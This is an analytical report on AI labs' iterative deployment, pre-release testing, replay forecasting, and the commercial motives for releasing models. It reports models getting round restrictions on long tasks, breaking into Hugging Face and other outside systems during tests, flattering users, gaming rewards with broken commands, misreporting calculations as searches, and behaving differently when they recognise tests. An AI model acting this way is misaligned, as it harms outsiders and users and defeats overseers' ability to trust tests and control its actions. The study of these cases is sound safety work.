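Releasing weaker models early can also give schools, employers and governments time to respond before stronger ones arrive. But the benefit shrinks if releases speed up the whole industry. Suppose that if labs showed the public nothing for four years, a dangerous system would arrive in ten, leaving the public six years to prepare. If labs release models now and the resulting race brings that system four years closer, the public still has six years to prepare, but safety researchers have four fewer years to work.

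Spreading the benefits is a good reason to release a useful model, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe, and a company could give the same reason for releasing almost any product. The benefits should be weighed against the risk, as in the economists' calculations. If a lab counts them as part of the safety argument, a very useful model may look safer than it is.

### The steps of a release

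OpenAI's published account implies roughly this sequence for a new model:

1. Staff describe how the model could contribute to serious harm, and build tests for the abilities that this would require.
2. They run the tests throughout training. They also train the model to follow safety rules and to resist users who try to get round them.
3. Outside testers look for ways to make the model misbehave, which the field calls red teaming.
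4. The company compares the results with thresholds it set in advance, decides whether its safeguards are strong enough, and publishes a summary known as a system card.
5. It opens access, either to the public or, for a riskier model, to trusted users or within a restricted setting.
6. It monitors use, responds to problems, and takes what it has learned into the next model.

Testing a model before opening access is pre-deployment assurance, while monitoring its use and building the next model follow the startup loop. OpenAI also says it borrows layered defences from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles, so that an accident happens only if every layer fails. This protection is weaker if one cause can defeat several layers. For example, a model that recognises tests might pass both the company's own checks and those of outside testers.

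Nolan points out that the 2025 statement did not mention staged deployment, in which a lab lets a small group use a model and studies the results before giving more people access. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful abilities before a developer has dealt with them. Both concerns apply most strongly to a model much more capable than its predecessor.

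### The rules that govern a release

OpenAI's thresholds come from its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in 2023 and revised in April 2025. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff, has a counterpart called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from 2023, defined safety levels modelled on those of biological laboratories and committed Anthropic to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version, from February 2026, replaced that commitment with a weaker one.

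| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main dangers it tracks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up its own improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated AI research |
| What it promises | Safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and during development for "Critical" | Its own safeguards, listed separately from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt |
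| What it publishes | Test results and safeguards, usually with a release | Regular reports on risk and a plan for improving safety |
| How rivals affect it | It may loosen requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | It promises to delay development if it leads the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant |

The 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework also removed mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk category, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 because of these dangers.

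Both frameworks resemble safety engineering more than the lean startup does, because they require a company to decide before a release which abilities would need stronger protection. But each company writes its own rules, judges its own compliance and can change the rules later. OpenAI describes revision as a built-in principle that keeps its framework from becoming obsolete, and updating tests that no longer work is reasonable. However, a company could also relax a threshold just as a model was about to cross it. OceanGate's record shows why outsiders should be able to see when a company does this.

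The provisions about rivals make sense for a company that expects other labs to continue if it stops. They also mean that one lab's carelessness can lower another's standards. Fudenberg and Koh modelled this kind of dependence, and the two frameworks make it company policy.

### Altman's defence in 2026

In early September 2026, Altman told Axios of the record, "It has all gone quite well so far" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). He added that the challenge gets harder as models become more capable, but that the tools for meeting it also improve. Later that month, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported his view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. By then, OpenAI's models had broken into outside systems, including Hugging Face's.

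In October Politico asked Altman how OpenAI's view of regulation differed from Anthropic's. He replied that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. *Sam Altman says the world must accept AI’s ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he would not trade those benefits for a guarantee of no hacks or scams, because he expected people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm. He did not extend this to catastrophic risks, telling Politico, "Accept bounded risks, accept risks that we understand".

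Altman also rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that a single lab should hold it and share out the gains, calling that "a completely unacceptable trade-off" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). Anthropic's spokesperson answered that its proposed rules would cover only frontier models. Altman had made a similar case in August, when he told an interviewer that he disagreed with people who would give up a lot of liberty for safety. TechRadar noted that OpenAI has published downloadable files for two models. Releasing them serves the liberty he was defending, but gives up the control that OpenAI kept over GPT-3.

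Altman's distinction between bounded and catastrophic risks is sensible, and few safety engineers would object to it, but it is hard to apply to iterative deployment. A lab releases a model partly to discover risks it does not yet understand, so it cannot know beforehand that all of them are bounded. Tests before release can rule out some catastrophic abilities, so iterative deployment relies on them more than Altman's emphasis on learning from use suggests.

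Altman's comparison of good and bad uses also leaves out how much good or harm each use does. If people put a model to 1,000 good uses for every bad one, but each good use is worth £1 and each bad one does £2,000 of damage, the world is worse off. Altman could reply that AI's good uses include curing diseases, which may be worth far more than a scam costs. Even then, the people who gain may not be the people who get hurt. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to let OpenAI's models break into its systems.

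Altman returned to the subject on 18 November at the New York Times' DealBook Summit. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：必须平衡AI安全与发展，没法让所有人满意* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the newspaper's account, he called the break-ins part of the learning process. He defended iterative deployment, saying that the only known way to make the technology safe is to face reality. He also complained that OpenAI could not please everyone, and said that if it simply went full speed ahead, people would beg it not to kill them all.

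A lab can learn something about how a model behaves in practice without releasing it to customers. For example, OpenAI's 2025 statement allows for testing a dangerous model in secure settings, limiting it to trusted users, or releasing only the tools that the model helped to invent. Theory is still useful when labs learn from experience. Trager thought the statement moved away from relying on theory to show that a system is safe, and he found this strange, since "it makes sense to rely on all the tools that we have".

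At the same summit, Altman said that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted" and criticised the race between developers (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that independent researchers from organisations including METR and Apollo Research would assess its models. This was a voluntary step towards the outside scrutiny that OceanGate avoided.

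### Whether the policy came from Silicon Valley

OpenAI has close ties to the startup world where the lean startup method developed. Altman was president of Y Combinator, the firm that Paul Graham co-founded, from 2014 to 2019, according to his biography on the page for OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026). He co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was previously chief technology officer of Stripe, a payments company that Y Combinator funded.

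OpenAI's staff also used language similar to Ries's. In 2025 they wrote that they took incremental steps and measured continuously "instead of working backward from hypothetical end states." Ries had likewise preferred real failures to predicted ones at IMVU.

Former OpenAI employees have said the company put products first. Jan Leike, who co-led its research on controlling superintelligence, left in 2024 and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Nolan also reports, citing half a dozen people familiar with Leike's team, that OpenAI never gave the team the 20% of computing power it had promised. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, estimated that nearly half of the staff who focused on long-term risks had left by August 2024. These accounts come from people who disagreed with the company, and they are better evidence of its priorities after ChatGPT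 than of why it adopted iterative deployment.

According to the Chinese report, Brockman said at the DealBook Summit that models had become so capable that developers had to think about safety, security and alignment, and he called this a huge cultural shift for the whole industry. OpenAI had been writing about safety since before GPT-2, but his remark fits the former employees' view that safety had not been central to the company's everyday work.

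With GPT-2, however, people who worried about safety helped to develop the practice of releasing models step by step. OpenAI was a nonprofit without a product when it withheld the full model, and it named biotechnology and cybersecurity, not startups, as fields with long debates about responsible publication. A founder following Graham's advice would have released GPT-2 at once. Some AI researchers wanted the same because they valued openness, while The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold it. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement with Brundage and others, later helped to found Anthropic.

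The claim that AI improves gradually does not depend on startup culture either. Christiano infers it from how developers train their systems. But the claim does not justify public release by itself. If today's model resembles tomorrow's, a lab can learn about tomorrow's by studying today's in private. To justify public release, OpenAI must also argue that ordinary use reveals problems private testing would miss, which is the lesson startups drew from web software.

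Whether iterative deployment is the right policy depends on the faults a model may have, not on the policy's origins. Responsible disclosure came from careful security researchers, but it assumes that someone can repair the flaw during the delay, and OpenAI could not repair readers' susceptibility to false news. Staged rollouts came from web companies, yet one would have contained CrowdStrike's faulty update.

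Knowing why a lab releases models helps predict when it will stop. If OpenAI releases models because it believes progress is gradual, a sudden jump in their abilities should make it hold the next one back. A company that releases models out of habit or for revenue would look for another reason to keep releasing them. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, but only if a lab uses it partly "to figure out when to stop". In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face.

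## What public release and pre-release testing have caught

Most of the evidence on whether release reveals problems that private testing misses comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts of particular cases. These cases probably make release look more necessary than it is, because faults that testers fix before release rarely become public. They are better evidence of which kinds of faults each method misses, how long corrections take, and who gets hurt in the meantime.

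### Misuse of GPT-3

OpenAI expected people to misuse GPT-3 mainly for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It designed its rules and monitoring around that danger and a few others it had studied, and it limited the length of answers so that propagandists could not easily produce long articles.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that, in nearly two years of use, staff had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing the model, often for purposes staff had not expected or had expected to be rarer. Some sent spam for dubious medical products, and others role-played racist fantasies. A pilot study showed that limiting the length of answers had little effect on how often people broke the rules. Staff came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger.

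Academic tests had not prepared OpenAI for this. Some measured one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, and others used multiple-choice questions that did not resemble real requests. OpenAI built its own tests and filtered the training data for later models with software that recognised harmful text.

GPT-3 is a good example of learning by use, because nobody had thought to test for pill adverts. A waiting list limited the harm by keeping the number of customers small for most of that time. OpenAI's corrections were uneven, and it admitted that it had been slower to act where it had no clear policy.

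The count of hundreds includes only the people OpenAI caught. Spammers who send thousands of adverts are easier to spot than competent propagandists, who would try to look like ordinary customers. The evidence that spam was common is therefore stronger than the evidence that influence operations were uncommon.

### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and by the next day every user had it. The new version praised almost any idea. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive plans. In AI development, "sycophancy" means a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests.

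OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes rate agreement highly, and OpenAI thinks the combined changes weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Wentworth had warned that training on human ratings would favour the mistakes that people overlook.

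OpenAI's automated tests gave good results. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, not vulnerable ones. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test that could have confirmed this. OpenAI released the new version on the basis of the test and trial results, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

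By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The episode lasted only about five days, but people may have acted on the model's encouragement in that time, and OpenAI did not estimate how many.

Running the small trial for longer could not have caught this fault, because the trial measured whether users liked the answers, and they did. Expert testers noticed something first, and then public complaints made the fault impossible to ignore. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block releases over a model's behaviour even when the figures looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, so at least the first people exposed would have agreed to it.

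### Harm that surfaced slowly

In the same review, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Some of these people were in crisis. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes the 120-day plan that OpenAI announced that September, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch. The company had begun sending some conversations that showed acute distress to models that follow safety rules more consistently, and was strengthening its protections for teenagers.

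In October OpenAI published estimates of how many users were affected. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives them as shares of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Per 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 |
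| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 |

The groups overlap. The figures also do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many of these users would have been in distress without it and it may have helped some of them. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can alter the numbers considerably.

OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut poor responses in these areas by 65% to 80%. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new version behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77%, according to automated grading. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI defined and measured it itself, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with each other on whether a response was good only 71% to 77% of the time.

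Several families blame ChatGPT for a relative's death. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026) accuses OpenAI of negligence over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His father is among those suing in San Francisco, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (1 December 2026).

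Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states filed separate suits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety while ChatGPT assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it, encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also allege that OpenAI hurried from one model to the next with too little testing. Even a verdict about one person's death would not establish how often a chatbot contributes to such deaths.

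A small trial could not have answered that question either. Suppose that each year one in 10,000 users of a chatbot dies by suicide for reasons unrelated to it, and that a new model raises this risk by 10%. If a lab gave the new model to 100,000 people for a month, it would expect about 0.9 deaths among them, compared with 0.8 under the old model. Even if the lab learned of every death, it could not tell the two models apart. If 100 million people used the new model for a year, the same increase would mean 1,000 extra deaths.

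A lab has to look for signs that appear before deaths do, such as bad replies to people in distress, which are far more common and which clinicians can judge. OpenAI could have started looking sooner. The danger was foreseeable, since the company's 2022 account of GPT-3 lists self-harm among the kinds of text its software already detected. The company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests only in October 2025. A list of hazards that included lonely or suicidal users might have led it to do so before millions of people were relying on the product.

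### A fault that appeared in limited internal use

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model designed to work alone for very long periods had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company let a limited number of its own staff use the model and monitored what it did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes unwanted actions that testing before this internal use had missed.

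Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI assigned it a public contest in training small language models and told it to post the results only on Slack. The contest's instructions called for entrants to publish their work, so the model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions and published its results. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, but a series of actions that each looked acceptable could still lead to something nobody would have approved.

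OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the model's actions across the whole task and can stop the work. When staff replayed tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access.

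One of those "minor" cases was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop, but did no damage because it timed out. A safety engineer would probably treat that as a near miss and judge its severity by the damage it could have done. Even the harmless publication was hard to reverse. OpenAI withdrew the contest entry quickly, but other entrants had already used its method to set new records.

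OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The experience is good evidence that a fixed set of tests can't cover everything a new kind of model will do. But the company learned this from its own staff rather than customers, under close monitoring, and could withdraw the model at any time. That meets the five conditions for safe iteration much better than a public launch does, so the case supports starting small.

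### Replaying old conversations before release

OpenAI has also tried to predict what a release would reveal before making it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method that replays past conversations through a new model. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. One automated system searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, while another model counts the known kinds. After release, the researchers take the same measurements on real conversations to check their forecasts.

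OpenAI studied about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 released between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last of these, GPT-5.4, it fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although it had updated the method after the model's release. The company's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the typical forecast across the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a model misbehaved in 10 replies out of 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

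The replays predicted large changes better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. Of 13 cases where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the usual tests in 7.

The replays had a harder time beating a forecast that rates would not change. They were more accurate for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. They did better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed a lot. A lab most needs to know about those cases, but it can't tell beforehand which they will be.

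The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the result as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute the error to differences between the replay system and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix. They also found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. That result is encouraging, but it covers one fairly common fault and was obtained in hindsight.

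Models that operate other software are harder to replay, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The researchers instead used another model to imitate the software's responses, and tried this on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When a judging model had to pick the real session from a pair, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Before release, these replays also showed that GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

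Replaying past conversations with a new model can't measure misbehaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A fault at that rate would still appear 5,000 times in a billion messages. If a catastrophic failure happened once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million would have about a 90% chance of missing it. Replays are based on what people asked of the old model, so they may miss new uses of a more capable one. They examine a single reply, so they would probably not reveal how talking to a chatbot every night for months affects a user.

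Replays also need conversations from an earlier release. The researchers tested a substitute available to outsiders, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, so an independent auditor could get a useful but rougher forecast.

### Tests that harmed outsiders

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Axios reported that the company had seen warning signs weeks before the breach (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

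OpenAI then took ten days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI models were responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Meanwhile, Hugging Face had to investigate without knowing who the attacker was. It asked two Anthropic models to analyse its records of the attack, but safeguards meant to stop attackers made them refuse because the records contained real attack commands. This slowed the investigation, and Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead.

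The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. The company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The test instructions had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In one incident the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another it published harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers.

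The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed and which had gone undetected since January. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing, in which the model had internet access by design.

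Labs run these tests without their usual safeguards to learn what a model could do if the safeguards failed. That is sensible, but the tests then depend on keeping the model contained. Neither Hugging Face nor the organisations that Claude entered had agreed to take part, and switching off a model does not return stolen data.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a fuller assessment in September, it reported that the models had also behaved badly, ignoring evidence that the systems were real and taking reckless steps to finish their tasks. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of problems this severe.

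Anthropic then built a simulated version of the situation. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most worrying incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The real rates are probably lower, since the system running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, testing exposed the fault easily once the test's designers knew what to look for, and Anthropic now runs such tests before release. METR has also agreed to investigate, with access to the company's records and staff.

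### Models that recognise tests

Williams and colleagues also gave records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of the ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones, so it could hardly distinguish a replay from real use.

Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. The possibility of an alignment test came up in GPT-5.2's written reasoning in about 27% of tests designed to provoke scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A model may also recognise a test without writing that down.

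Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in them. If a lab runs 1,000 tests, the model will fail to recognise about ten of them. The chance that it behaves well in all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The lab will probably see no failures and conclude, by the rule of three, that the true rate is below 0.3%, when it is actually 1%.

In Anthropic's incidents, models made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as part of a test. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But when researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on. Anthropic later regretted drawing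 such strong conclusions in July about what Claude believed from what Claude had written.

In the simulated versions, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. Nobody can be sure from those runs whether the models would have stopped if the victims had been real. Replays solve this problem for ordinary conversations but help less with dangerous situations such as hacking, where real examples are rare and a convincing imitation is hard to build.

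### What each method can detect

| Case | What testing found beforehand | What use revealed | Time to correct | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 misuse | Risks of propaganda and malware | Medical spam and racist role-play | Varied, and slower without a clear policy | Probably the people who received the spam |
| GPT-4o update | Good scores, but some testers had doubts | Flattery and support for delusions | About five days | Users who acted on bad encouragement, number unknown |
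| Self-harm | Some tests on suicide, but no standard test for emotional reliance | Users in crisis, then lawsuits | Nearly three years to the 2025 safeguards | Users and their families, though the cause is in dispute |
| Long-running model | Missed the unwanted actions | Attempts to get round restrictions | Pause of unstated length | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| Break-ins during tests | Audits before release gave no warning | The tests themselves caused the harm | Up to seven months to notice | Hugging Face and other outside organisations |

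Pre-release testing works best for dangers people have already thought of, such as a model's ability to help build weapons. A lab can look for those without exposing the public, provided it keeps the model contained. But it may miss a fault that nobody has imagined or that the model hides during tests.

A small release reveals common problems that appear quickly, especially when the lab watches closely, as OpenAI did with GPT-3's early customers. It can miss harms that take months to develop or that come from behavior users enjoy. A full release will eventually expose rarer faults, but by then they affect many more people, and the lab may still learn of them only through complaints or lawsuits.

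A lab that combines public release and pre-release testing can still learn more than from either alone. OpenAI turned its long-running model's failures into tests, and Anthropic did the same after the break-ins. These tests can stop a known fault from returning, but only after someone has noticed or been harmed by the first failure. Several of these cases had earlier signs, including the testers' doubts about GPT-4o and the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. Acting on those signs would have spared some people harm without any new testing method.

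## User data, revenue and the motives for release

When a lab releases a model, it learns about the model's faults, but it also gains income, a higher valuation and data for training the next model. Some critics think these commercial gains explain most releases, and that labs cite safety as a justification.

### The data flywheel

A data flywheel is a cycle in which users produce data that improves the product, which attracts more users. For a chatbot, it works roughly like this:

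1. A user asks a question, and the company stores the conversation. The user may then press thumbs up or thumbs down, correct the answer in the next message, or give up.
2. The company separates the conversation from the user's account and filters out sensitive details.
3. Staff or software turn some conversations into training material. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, for example, human reviewers judge whether answers in a sample of chats were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones.
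4. The company trains a new version on this material, tests it and releases it.
5. If the new version is better, more people use it and produce more data.

A coding agent, which edits and runs programs on its own, gives its maker clearer evidence of whether its output was useful than a chatbot does, because the maker can see whether the programmer kept the agent's code.

Each company's default settings partly determine how much user data reaches the training stage. OpenAI turns data sharing on for the Free, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*, and users who object have to switch it off. Anthropic did not ask ordinary customers for permission to train on their chats until 2025. It gave them until 8 October to decide, after which they had to make a choice to keep using Claude. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025)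 gave a safety reason, that the chats would help the company detect harmful content without flagging harmless conversations, and a commercial one, that they would make future models better at coding and reasoning.

Users who opt out of model training can still provide training data by rating an answer. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that a thumbs-down rating may let the company train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule.

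| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal chats | May train on them unless the user opts out | May train on them if the user agrees | May train on them while the "Keep activity" setting is on |
| Rating an answer | May train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out | May train on the whole conversation and keep it for up to five years | With the setting off, collects up to the last 24 hours of chats |
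| Business accounts | Does not train on them unless the customer opts in | Covers them under separate terms | May apply different terms to work and school accounts |

Anthropic may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that detect misuse, whether or not the user agreed to training.

Businesses pay for much of the industry's growth. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The 2025 change did not cover customers who use Claude that way. Many paying customers therefore contribute little to the flywheel.

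### Training on live users at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor uses the responses for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its actions and penalising others. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance that the programmer accepts a suggestion is p, the expected reward for showing it is:

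0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when its suggestion would probably be unwelcome.

Cursor's training method needs data from the model it is improving. After each update, the old data no longer fit, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect more. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and programmers would still accept about 25, but they would ignore 54 instead of 75.

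Cursor later applied this approach to Composer, its coding agent, releasing a new version as often as every five hours after automated tests. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that in live comparisons between versions, this training increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied replies from users by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but the company can keep training the agent on new responses.

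Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask users questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor's engineers argue that such exploits are less likely to succeed with live users, because people trying to finish their work will object. This depends on users noticing the behavior and minding it. Users liked the flattery in the 2025 GPT-4o update, and Cursor found the problem with questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code.

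A five-hour cycle leaves time for automated tests, but not for outside testers who need days. That schedule is reasonable for an editing tool, because a programmer can undo a bad edit. A lab that updated a frontier model this often would have to be confident that no single update could add a dangerous ability.

### Whether user data keeps rivals out

Economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright doubt that customer data usually protects a company for long. In *Is knowledge power?*, they argue that to do so, the data must add a lot of value, keep that value over time, and be hard to replace, and rivals must be unable to copy the resulting improvements. Chatbots do badly on several of these conditions. A lab with few users can pay people to write and grade answers. It can also train its model on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation, so each public release gives rivals answers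 to train on.

The data flywheel is stronger where rare cases matter. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver-assistance systems, where improving accuracy from 99% to 99.99% takes far more data than reaching 90% but may be worth much more because lives depend on it. *Echo* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents. Agents inside companies meet unusual requirements and private business rules that never appear on the internet, and the paper predicts that the ability to learn from them will become the main barrier to competitors.

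The best measurements of how much user data improves a product come from web search. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) uses Microsoft's records to estimate how much its search engine, Bing, improves as it collects more data. Each doubling of the data improved Bing by about the same small amount. Access to Google's much larger collection would raise the share of Bing searches in which users click on a result only from 23.5% to 24.8%. The economists call this part of their study more speculative than the rest, and a chatbot may learn from users differently than a search engine does.

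A small model shows what such diminishing returns would mean for labs. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) assumes that a lab's stock of useful data grows with use while older data gradually goes out of date. If use adds ηQ units a month and a fraction μ of the stock becomes obsolete, the stock stops growing when:

ηQ = μD, so D = ηQ / μ

A lab with ten times as many users as a rival gets ten times as much useful data. If each doubling of data adds one point to a model's quality, the larger lab leads by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 points. If every lab gains one point a month from research and more computing power, the smaller lab is a little over three months behind. These numbers are invented, but they show how a large lead in users can become a lead of only a few months in quality.

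The calculation assumes that the ratio of users stays the same. If people switch readily to a slightly better model, the leader's data advantage keeps growing. In the 2026 model, several labs can coexist when this feedback is weak, but one takes the market when the feedback passes a threshold. *Competing Bandits* (2020) reaches a similar result and warns that economists who rely on diminishing returns often ignore competition. A company whose experiments temporarily make its product a little worse may lose the users it needs to learn from. This gives a lab a reason to avoid experiments that might annoy users, including some that could make its model safer.

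So far, labs with fewer users have kept up. Anthropic was already one of the leading labs when it started asking ordinary customers for their chats in 2025, although ChatGPT had many times more users. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had a small audience when its R1 model came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests in January 2025. These examples suggest that user data has not been decisive, but they don't show how much faster those labs would have improved with more of it.

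An early release may also win customers for reasons unrelated to data. Allcott and colleagues paid Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks. Of those who accepted, 33% kept using it afterward, often because they found it better than they had expected. People who have never tried a rival may stay with the product they know, which would give the first popular chatbot an advantage.

### Money, shares and staff

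Training frontier models is so expensive that a lab needs either large revenues or investors who expect them. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times what it had been a year earlier, according to its prospectus. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes it had issued. Its operating loss was $693 million, and for the first time its operations brought in more cash than they used.

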